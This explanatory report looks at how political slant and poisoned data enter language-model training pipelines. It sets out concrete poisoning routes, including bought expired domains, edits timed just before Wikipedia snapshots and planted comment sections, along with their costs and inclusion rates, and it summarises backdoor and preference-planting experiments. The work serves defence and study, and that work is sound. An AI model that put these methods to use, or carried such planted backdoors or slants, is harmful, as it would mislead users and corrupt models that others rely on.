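# Data security and ideological infiltration in AI training pipelines

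## What does it mean to insert ideology through training data?

Inserting ideology through training data means adding, removing or relabeling some of that data, or changing how much it counts in training, so that the finished model leans a particular way. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, produces text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, while an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Researchers generally assume that the model's usual position on a war, a party or a tax comes from this text and from the examples developers later use to shape its answers. Much of this material comes from people the developer has never met.

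People mostly apply the word "ideological" to views they reject. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, point out that a centrist position is also an ideology, and that supposedly neutral texts are sometimes not neutral. They prefer the word "stance" to "bias" because readers tend to assume that a bias needs correcting. Here, "slant" means a consistent tilt in a model's answers for or against a government, party, group or doctrine, regardless of who holds the doctrine or how respectable it is.

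Public vocabulary is less consistent. Western sources write about foreign influence or "LLM grooming", which means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb or cite it. Chinese sources use "ideological infiltration", the government's term for foreign efforts to spread hostile political ideas, and since 2026 officials have applied it to poisoned AI data. Both sets of terms mainly describe foreign actors, and neither fits a slant that a domestic government or the model's own developer introduces.

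### From a web page to an answer

A regional newspaper's website might publish the sentence "The river treaty was a surrender that foreign lenders forced on the north." Most companies do not publish their training data, so the best guide to what would happen to that sentence in training is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps.

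The training pipeline begins with collection. An automated crawler copies a newspaper article into an archive such as Common Crawl, a public store of web pages that many developers use to build their training datasets. The newspaper's owner and journalists can therefore add text to the data, and so can readers who comment under the article. Almost anyone can add text by editing Wikipedia. The developer does not control the wording and usually does not know who wrote it.

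During curation, which comes next, software extracts the text from each page, removes duplicates, sorts pages by topic and scores their quality. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of pages are dropped and the top 5 per cent are included seven times. The treaty sentence may therefore be removed or repeated seven times for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The Olmo developers also raised the share of science and software pages because this improved test results, which presumably changes how much political text a model is trained on. The engineers who choose the filters and proportions control the data at this stage, and an outsider can only try to make a page resemble pages that the filter scores highly.

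Developers also use AI models to reword some training text. Late in its training, the Olmo 3 base model went through a stage of 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of more carefully chosen material, part of which other companies' models had rewritten. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9 per cent of that stage. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, which make up another 3 per cent. If the treaty sentence had been in a Wikipedia article, it might have reached the model as a question about who forced the treaty on the north, with the newspaper's opinion as the correct answer. The companies that made the rewriting models therefore indirectly influence the text.

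In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model processes the whole corpus. At each point, the algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows and slightly adjusts the weights. The treaty sentence is about fifteen tokens long and Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion, so a single copy makes up roughly one part in 400 billion. One copy almost certainly has no measurable effect, but a large number of pages taking the same position on an obscure treaty might. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

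Fine-tuning teaches the model how to behave. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to imitate them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an example pipeline in which this material is small in quantity and high in quality, the reverse of raw web text. Instead of the newspaper's sentence, it might contain an example in which a user asks whether the river treaty was fair and the approved answer calls it a surrender, or a sensible compromise. Employees, contractors and hired writers can add such an example. Other models generated many of the examples for Olmo 3, which gives the makers of those models some influence too.

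In preference training, a labeller, who may be a person or another model, compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Training on many of these comparisons pushes the model towards the kind of answer labellers prefer. If they regularly favour answers that describe a treaty as a surrender, the model shifts towards that description, even though nobody has written anything new about the treaty.

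The later training stages use far less data than pretraining. Ceron and colleagues put the main Olmo 3 pretraining collection at 4.05 terabytes, the fine-tuning set they examined at 3 gigabytes and the preference set at 810 megabytes. A page-sized item therefore makes up about 5,000 times as large a share of the preference data as it would of the pretraining data. An item's share of the data is only a rough guide to its influence, but it helps explain why a small group of labellers could influence a model as much as a large network of websites.

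When a user asks about the treaty, the model generates an answer using its weights. The system also gives the model the developer's standing instructions, which users normally do not see, and any web pages it looks up. Either can slant the answer on its own.

### A slant needs no attacker

Ceron and colleagues tested the assumption that models' political leanings come from their training data. They sampled about 1.4 million documents from the training collections of three model families and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4 per cent of the pretraining documents were classified as left- or right-leaning, compared with about 2.5 per cent of the documents from later training stages. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29.

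They then compared data and models on eight policy issues, among them migration and the welfare state. For the data, the score on an issue was

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. For the models, they took 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries and collected 2,160 answers to each, across many rewordings, so that only a consistent position would register as a stance. The two sets of scores rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.88. Most base models already showed the pattern, before any fine-tuning.

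A correlation across eight issues and three model families does not prove that the documents caused the stances. On a test set of news articles, the sorting method caught 75 per cent of right-leaning pieces but only 59 per cent of left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger than reported. A left–right scale also misses many relevant biases, such as favouring one side in a foreign war. Still, the study found a marked imbalance without looking for any attack, so a model's political tilt is not by itself evidence of tampering.

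### Data poisoning and its three aims

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley et al., 2025) counts any adversarial attack on training or fine-tuning as poisoning. It traces the idea in deep neural networks to image recognition, where an attacker digitally placed stickers on pictures of stop signs so that the trained system would misread signs with the sticker. Attackers have more opportunities to poison language models because these models are trained in several stages. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao et al., 2025) lists pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training as possible targets.

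Some attackers only want to degrade a model, so that it makes more mistakes everywhere and people stop relying on it. Security researchers call this an availability attack. It could hurt a rival's product or make a model useless in one language, but it carries no political message.

A backdoor is more selective, because the attacker plants behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a phrase or topic, is present. A political backdoor might make a model give hostile answers whenever a question names a certain politician, but leave it balanced on every standard test. Ordinary evaluation would probably miss it, because the testers would have to guess the trigger.

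Shifting a model's general slant requires no trigger. The attacker wants the model to lean the same way whenever a subject comes up, both in its choice of words and in which facts it puts first. Most ideological insertion is of this kind, and backdoors are an occasional variant.

The standard classifications fit a general slant rather poorly, because researchers developed many of them for systems that label things with one correct label, such as stop signs, and the river treaty has no such label. The closest attack in the security literature leaves a system's overall accuracy intact but distorts its results for one group. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, gives the hypothetical case of a tool for flagging online radicalisation that works well in general but wrongly marks posts from one religious minority as high-risk.

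Hershkovitz also explains why the method might appeal to a propagandist. Ordinary propaganda has to reach and persuade its audience, whereas a person who asks a poisoned model for a summary may never see the original material. He is inconsistent about how far this has gone. He describes such attacks on deployed language models as largely theoretical, yet in his executive summary he calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". The second statement covers machine learning in general, including image recognition and medical prediction, so the first applies better to chatbots.

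### Training and retrieval

Many chatbots look up web pages or documents when a user asks a question and base the answer partly on what they find. This process, called retrieval, does not change the trained model. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat control over training data and control over the documents a system reads at run time as separate capabilities. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise places poisoning mainly in pretraining and fine-tuning and discusses the risks of retrieval separately.

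The remedy depends on how the surrender story reached the chatbot. If the chatbot repeats the story because it has just read the newspaper's page, the operator can block the site, and the next answer will not draw on it. If the story came in through pretraining, blocking the site or deleting the article from the web does not change the model, because the weights already hold the story's influence mixed with that of everything else in the training data.

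Later training does not reliably remove such content either. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which behaviour planted through 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data survived fine-tuning and preference training. Developers can try to remove the influence of particular documents by adjusting the weights, but Vassilev and colleagues class this as approximate. The exact method is retraining without the documents, from the beginning or from a saved version. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a small model by commercial standards, the original run took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million.

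Public reports often fail to distinguish between material used to train a model and material it retrieves when answering. When a chatbot cites an article from the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites, the link shows that the system retrieved the page, but not that the page was used in training. Hershkovitz lists the network among real-world cases of data poisoning, though he says only that its material may later enter training data or surface through retrieval. A crude check is to ask the same question again with web search switched off. If the slant disappears, retrieval is the likely source; if it remains, it probably comes from the weights or from the developer's standing instructions.

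The separation between retrieved documents and training data can break down over time. Hershkovitz notes that developers sometimes use retrieved documents in later rounds of training, and content from a bad source that somebody could have blocked then becomes part of the model.

### Who can write to the data

When attackers try to insert a political slant, sorting them by access is more useful than sorting them by identity and motive. One government could publish websites, own a labelling firm, recruit an employee and pass a law, and each route calls for a different defence. Security writers usually sort by identity and motive; Hershkovitz, for instance, discusses states, their contractors, insiders, business rivals and criminals. The examples in the table are invented.

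| Actor | Access | A slant the actor could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who publishes | Web pages, comments, wiki edits | The model gives one side's account of a border war as settled fact |
| Supplier of data or labels | Purchased text, example answers, preference judgements | The model favours answers that flatter the ruling party in the labellers' country |
| Insider | Filters, fine-tuning examples, instructions to labellers | The model knows little of the religious press, because an engineer set the filter to reject it |
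| Owner or government | Rules for the whole pipeline | The model repeats the official version of a past massacre, or avoids the subject |

Outsiders are the most numerous, but they cannot see whether their pages survived curation or how many copies entered the training data, and they may wait months for a model that shows any effect. Suppliers work closer to the finished product, on data sets small enough for a modest number of items to have an effect, but the developer knows who they are and can compare their work with others'. Insiders can check the result and correct it. They may act out of grievance or, as Hershkovitz warns, on behalf of a foreign service that has recruited them.

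Owners and governments, unlike outside attackers, do not need to hide their influence on a model. Vassilev and colleagues define an attack on a system's integrity as one that makes it "misperform against its intended objectives", and a model's owner sets those objectives, within legal limits. A company that tells its labellers to prefer one account of the river treaty is therefore not poisoning the model in this technical sense, and neither is a ministry that requires the company to do so. But a user who asks about the treaty may get the same answer as from a model that a foreign propagandist had tampered with.

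## How can outsiders get their text into a training corpus?

Outsiders can publish websites for crawlers to find, buy expired web addresses that a dataset still lists, edit a shared source such as Wikipedia, or post on other people's pages. None of these routes guarantees inclusion, because a crawler has to fetch the text and curation then discards most of what crawlers fetch. The first studies examined only whether an outsider could put text or images where a developer would collect them. More recent work also estimates how much of that material would get through curation.

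### Running websites for crawlers

A website's owner controls every word on it, but has to attract a crawler. Common Crawl fetches about three billion pages per cycle and chooses them partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site lies to the core of the web. The formula appears in Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), summed over every other site u,

where d(v,u) is the number of links separating site v from site u. A site gains 1 for each site one link away, a half for each site two links away, and so on. A propagandist who sets up a hundred new sites and links them all to one another adds at most 99 to each site's score. An established newspaper three links away from ten million other sites gains more than three million from those sites alone. Common Crawl therefore considers the measure harder to manipulate than PageRank, which scores a site by the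 important sites that link to it.

Pages with no real readership do get in, however. The clearest evidence comes from tools that opponents of AI training use to frustrate it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of these tools. A "tarpit" serves crawlers an endless maze of machine-generated pages, and a service called Poison Fountain supplies fluent prose and computer code with deliberate errors. Of eight public sites that members of online communities had identified as serving such material, three had output in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026, a total of 564 distinct documents. The tools' own developers ran all three sites, so the result is weak evidence about the many ordinary websites that may have installed such tools. One of the other sites blocked AI crawlers. Another assembled its pages in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl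 stored them without their content.

Far fewer of these pages reach a finished dataset. Zhang and colleagues searched a part of FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, that holds more than 443 million documents. The two crawls behind that part had captured 36 pages from one tarpit, and the search found one of them. Its text was word salad ("the Red Sox against the Dutch"), yet FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. A single page of nonsense has no political effect, but this one did get from one developer's server into a released training set.

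Reputable publishers are withdrawing their text. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 60.0 per cent of reputable news sites with such a file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. A crawler that honours these requests will collect relatively more from unreliable sites, even if propagandists do nothing. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the percentages are of sites, not of the text that ends up in a corpus.

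### Buying expired domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could alter training data. In hundreds of earlier papers on data poisoning, researchers had assumed that an attacker could do this and studied the effects.

The first method is to buy expired domains that appear in datasets for training image models. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, such lists don't include the images themselves, so each user downloads them from the listed addresses. If a domain's owner lets the registration lapse, anyone can buy the domain and serve a different picture from the same address. The buyer cannot change the captions, but could choose a domain whose captions name a particular politician and supply unflattering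 or misleading pictures.

A buyer could have acquired enough expired domains to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. For $1,000, the buyer could have controlled at least 0.05 per cent of that dataset, or 0.61 per cent of FaceScrub, a much smaller collection of celebrity faces from 2014. Older datasets tend to contain more expired domains, but new ones contain them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release about 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for $1,000.

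To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought several domains from each list, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each target and leaving the captions unchanged. The trained model misidentified the chosen picture in six cases out of ten. They found no sign that anyone had already used the method in the two datasets they checked. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing ads on it.

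Dataset makers can fix this by publishing a cryptographic hash with each address, a short code computed from the image file that no longer matches if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and the most popular downloading program has an option to check them. But the check also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched. A developer who turns on the check therefore gets only about a third of the original dataset, and some will leave it off to get more data. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes at all.

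Text corpora are less exposed to this attack because buying a domain does not change the copies of its pages that Common Crawl has already stored.

### Editing Wikipedia before it is copied

Carlini and colleagues used Wikipedia to demonstrate a different weakness, which affects stored copies. Wikipedia asks developers to use its periodic snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers undo a good deal of vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do so keeps the vandalised version. Because the snapshots followed a predictable schedule, an attacker could have made edits just before them. The researchers estimated that 6.5 per cent of English articles were vulnerable to this.

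The researchers calculated that figure from records of past edits and reversions, without changing anything on Wikipedia themselves. They concede that limits on editing speed and bans on offending accounts would probably keep anyone from reaching it. The figure is better read as a measure of the gap in the copying process than as a forecast of what a campaign would achieve.

Of 35 non-English Wikipedias, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Estimates across the languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones. Someone who wanted to change how the river treaty is described might therefore have more success editing the local-language article than the English one.

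Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or delay each snapshot's release and first apply trusted moderators' corrections. By their figures for English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. They notified Wikipedia but do not report that it adopted either proposal, which is a weaker outcome than for the hashes. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page, the foundation has since deprecated the old database dumps and offers a new kind of export. It is unclear whether the new exports remove the vulnerability.

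Even a long delay helps only if moderators recognise an edit as malicious. Crude vandalism is easy to spot, but a slanted sentence about a treaty that cites a newspaper article may look like an ordinary contribution. If nobody objected to it, its author would not need to time the edit.

### Posting on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a small target because it makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, while pages from Common Crawl make up about 97 per cent. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the comment sections of ordinary websites. Commenters do not have to get a new site crawled, because they post on existing pages that may already be in the crawl.

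They estimated the chance that a planted comment would end up in the corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page passes filters),

where each probability after the first applies only to cases that passed the step before.

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and detected comment sections on 3.4 per cent. For the second, they took archived pages and replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, about 38 words long on average. They then ran the software that Dolma 3's developers used to extract text, and 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived. The third probability combines several of Dolma 3's filters. Basic rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8 per cent of the pages, the English-language filters let through 40.4 per cent of the remainder, and the quality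 filter let through 47.1 per cent of what was left:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055.

The full estimate is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13 per cent. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus, a number that an earlier experiment found sufficient to plant a backdoor, would need about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

attempts. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. It is also a tiny part of the web: the July 2026 archive from Common Crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, so 190,000 is about one page in 11,000.

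The calculation counts attempts on pages chosen at random, about 97 in every 100 of which have no comment section. A comment on a page that the crawler later fetches has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 per cent, chance of inclusion. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take roughly 6,300 comments on such pages, which makes the attack look considerably easier.

Other simplifications make it look easier than it is. The 3.4 per cent covers every page with a detectable comment system, including those that require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23 per cent, had forms open to people without an account. If an attacker could use only that share of the pages, the overall probability would fall to about 0.03 per cent and the number of random attempts would rise to around 820,000. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some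 comments, and this filtering can't be seen in a page's code. An outsider also cannot know which pages the next crawl will visit. These rough adjustments suggest that the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of perhaps ten.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison helps show how much of the corpus strangers can add text to, but it does not mean that a comment campaign would match Wikipedia's presence. Reaching 0.13 per cent would require trying to post on every page in the crawl. Comments would also make up a smaller share of the text than of the documents, because each is only a few dozen words on somebody else's page.

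For ethical reasons, the researchers simulated every injection on private test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform. They tested only the Dolma 3 pipeline. The large AI companies may use quite different crawlers and filters, so the rate for a commercial chatbot could be well above or below 0.13 per cent.

### What stops planted text

Some text never reaches the filters because of how crawlers store pages. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running its scripts, so anything a script would load is missing from the archive.

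Advertisements fail as a route into a text corpus because they are loaded by scripts that the crawler does not run. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. They found that 92.9 per cent were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. They then reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most slots now filled, but usually with a sealed frame whose contents the crawler could not read as part of the page, and none of the remaining text came from an advertiser. A propagandist who buys space through an automated advertising exchange is therefore very unlikely to influence a text corpus. The study excluded sponsored articles because a publisher has to approve each one, which makes them hard to place in bulk. However, they appear on the page as normal text and would presumably be treated like any other article.

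The filters remove most planted text, but they also remove most other text. In the comment experiment, 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments. The page around the comment evidently mattered most. Zhang and colleagues ran their material through reconstructions of three public pipelines, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, and the share that survived varied greatly.

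| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Text from the Nepenthes tarpit | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The deliberately faulty prose passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary web pages did, partly because only 28.1 per cent of the unfiltered pages were in English. Human checkers found invented facts, faulty logic or similar defects in about 70 per cent of a sample of the prose, but these errors made no difference to whether it passed. Most of the rejections came from a rule requiring most of a page's words to contain letters, which rejected genuine technical manuals even more often. DCLM's quality classifier, a small model trained to recognise good text, scored 42.6 per cent of the faulty prose above its threshold, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English pages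 from the crawl.

The filters were even weaker on code. A public code-filtering pipeline passed 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's programs and 95.0 per cent of real ones, although checkers found defects in two-thirds of the Poison Fountain programs they examined. The test assumed that somebody had already uploaded the programs to a public code archive.

These filters assess a document's form, which can be excellent even when its claims are false. The sentence that calls the river treaty a surrender is grammatical English of normal length, and a filter of this kind cannot detect whether historians would agree with it. Poison Fountain is not a political project, so the figures are only indirect evidence about propaganda. Still, there is no obvious reason why a competent partisan article would fare worse than a competent honest one.

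Rewriting by another model, as in the Olmo 3 pipeline, is more selective in what it removes. Graf and colleagues inserted several kinds of planted text into pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters, which an attacker might use to make a model produce gibberish, survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, and text that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0 per cent. But claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived in 65.3 per cent.

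A fourth kind of planted text paired harmful answers with a trigger, a meaningless string of letters. The harmful content survived rewriting in 70.0 per cent of documents and the trigger in 6.7 per cent. Rewriting seems to be a fairly good defence against a backdoor that depends on an odd string, because the paraphrasing model removes the string, but it is a poor defence against a slant, because an accurate paraphrase keeps the claim. The experiment did not cover political claims, which a rewriting model might soften or might restate as fact in an encyclopaedic tone.

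## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

The amount depends on what the attacker wants to plant. In the best-known experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a particular string of characters. People often cite that figure as if it applied to any change in any model. Other researchers tried to change which of two companies a model prefers, which is closer to a political slant. With a similar amount of text, they got a modest shift, and fine-tuning removed most of it.

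### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. This implied that larger models would be harder to attack, because they are trained on more text and an attacker would have to supply proportionally more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew.

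The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights, from scratch. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had recommended as an efficient use of computing power. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. These documents taught the model to produce random tokens after a rare trigger. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

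Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, a score that is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the model's output was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

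The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the total was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The planted text amounts to 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard corpus of 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion.

A second backdoor gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, on text that included poisoned examples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the share. However, the model needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of texts it processes between adjustments to its weights.

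*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* offers a possible explanation, worked out for a single artificial neuron. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), α is the strength of the trigger and π is the poisoned share of the data. If the neuron cannot learn new features, the strength an attack needs is proportional to π^(−1/2). If it can, the strength is proportional to π^(−1/4). Suppose the corpus grows 20-fold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, so that π falls to a twentieth. The necessary strength then rises by

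20^(1/2) ≈ 4.5 times without feature learning, or 20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1 times with it.

In this account, the attack gets harder as the corpus grows, but so slowly that an experiment with a conspicuous trigger might not detect the change. However, the account is based on a single neuron and may not apply to a language model.

### Common misreadings

Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the study, said in a web summary with the same title that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* likewise said that the corrupted data can disrupt models "regardless of their size". The experiment covered models of up to 13 billion parameters and corpora of up to 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3 trained on more than 20 times as many tokens. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security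 Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote more cautiously in its own account that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold for backdoors either. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied fine-tuning, found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common only from about 1,000 examples. The number of examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The threshold presumably depends on how difficult the behaviour is to learn and on the stage of training.

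The length of the documents is also overlooked. Graf and colleagues used 250 as the target in their estimate for planted comments, but those comments average only about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens. That is 3 per cent of the planted text in the original experiment, which did not test documents nearly as short as these comments.

### Why a political topic is different

The trigger in the gibberish experiment was a string that hardly ever occurs in ordinary writing. Everything the model learned about what comes after it came from the poisoned documents, and more clean text could not contradict them because none of it contained the trigger. A political subject has competing text. If n planted documents and c other documents discuss the same subject, the planted share of what the model reads about it is

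n / (n + c).

Almost no other documents contain a rare trigger, so the planted share of documents containing it stays near 100 per cent however large the corpus becomes. If 20,000 other documents discuss the river treaty, 250 planted ones make up 1.2 per cent of the total. If only 300 others do, the planted share is 45 per cent. The 250-document result therefore doesn't show that 250 articles can change a model's politics, although it gives some reason to worry about subjects that few people write about.

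The formula describes the data, and a model doesn't simply adopt the majority view. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) makes the distinction more formally. In one case, most of the features a model learns receive no poisoned examples and a few receive one. In the other, every feature receives many clean and many poisoned examples, and chance differences average out. The poison's effect grows at different rates in different cases, so there is no reason to expect one rule to cover both a secret trigger and a much-discussed war.

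*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested what happens when true and false training text compete. The researchers continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts. Each fact came in a true version and a plausible false one (that the capital of France is Marseille, for example), and they varied the share of false text. At 10 per cent false text, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time, and at 50 per cent they gave it 27 to 33 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent or more, every model gave it more than 55 per cent of the time, and the largest reached about 64 per cent. The proportion of unclear answers stayed roughly the same as the share of false text rose.

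When all the text was false, the answers began to shift after about 100,000 tokens. A model in the 10 per cent condition was trained on about that much false text in total but still seldom gave the false answer, which suggests that the true versions counteracted the false ones. The evidence is not conclusive, because every run was the same length, so a higher share of false text also meant more of it. The training text also covered only these facts, which made it far more concentrated than anything on the web. Political subjects also differ from facts such as the capital of France, because writers honestly disagree about questions such as whether a treaty was fair, so the competing text is already divided.

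### Planting a preference

The persistence result in section 1 comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained five models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For most of their tests, they poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, or 100 million tokens.

Three of their four attacks were backdoors, but the fourth, belief manipulation, needed no trigger. They planted conversations that favoured one side in 50 product comparisons, such as HP against Epson printers, and the wrong side in 50 factual ones, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. They then asked new questions about the same pairs and checked whether the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite. Even after fine-tuning and preference training on clean data, the poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than unpoisoned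 models did, on both products and facts.

This is the clearest evidence that planted text can shift a model's preferences without a trigger and that the shift can last. But the researchers planted 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. If they spread them evenly over the 100 comparisons, each one received about a million. They tried lower rates only for the gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001 per cent, so the study doesn't show how little text it takes to change a preference.

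Graf and colleagues did test lower rates. They trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, at about 40 tokens per parameter, and mixed in short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. They scored each model by how often it assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped, so 50 per cent means no preference. The table gives the rise in this score, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size and stage, for four of the five sizes.

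| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

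In the largest model, the lowest rate of poison raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5 to 63.7 per cent before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the poisoned model was only 2.3 points above the clean one. With a hundred times as much poison, the gap after fine-tuning was nearly the same, at 2.6 points. Each score comes from 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies, and the table has no margins of error, so differences this small could be partly due to chance.

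Graf and colleagues also removed the labels that made the planted text look like a conversation, which made it more like what people post. At the 0.1 per cent rate, this version moved the largest base model by 18.2 points, almost as much as the labelled version. After fine-tuning, that model was 0.3 points below the clean one.

These were companies, not political causes. A corpus probably contains few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault on rough roads, but a lot of argument about any government. Many developers also use later training to make their models give balanced answers on politics, and few are likely to do so for cars. Both differences suggest that a political slant would be harder to plant, but nobody has measured by how much.

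### Half a million tokens

The lowest rate in the Graf experiment sounds like a larger attack than the 250 documents, since 0.001 per cent is about six times 0.00016 per cent. In tokens the two are close. A model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 40 tokens per parameter reads 52 billion tokens, and

52,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 520,000 tokens,

compared with 420,000 for the 250 documents. Roughly half a million tokens installed a reliable trigger in a model of 13 billion parameters. In a model a tenth of that size, roughly half a million tokens produced a tilt of 11 points, of which fine-tuning left about 2. The comparison somewhat flatters the backdoor, because Souly and colleagues did not fine-tune their 13-billion-parameter models. Their gibberish trigger never went through the step that removed most of the company preference.

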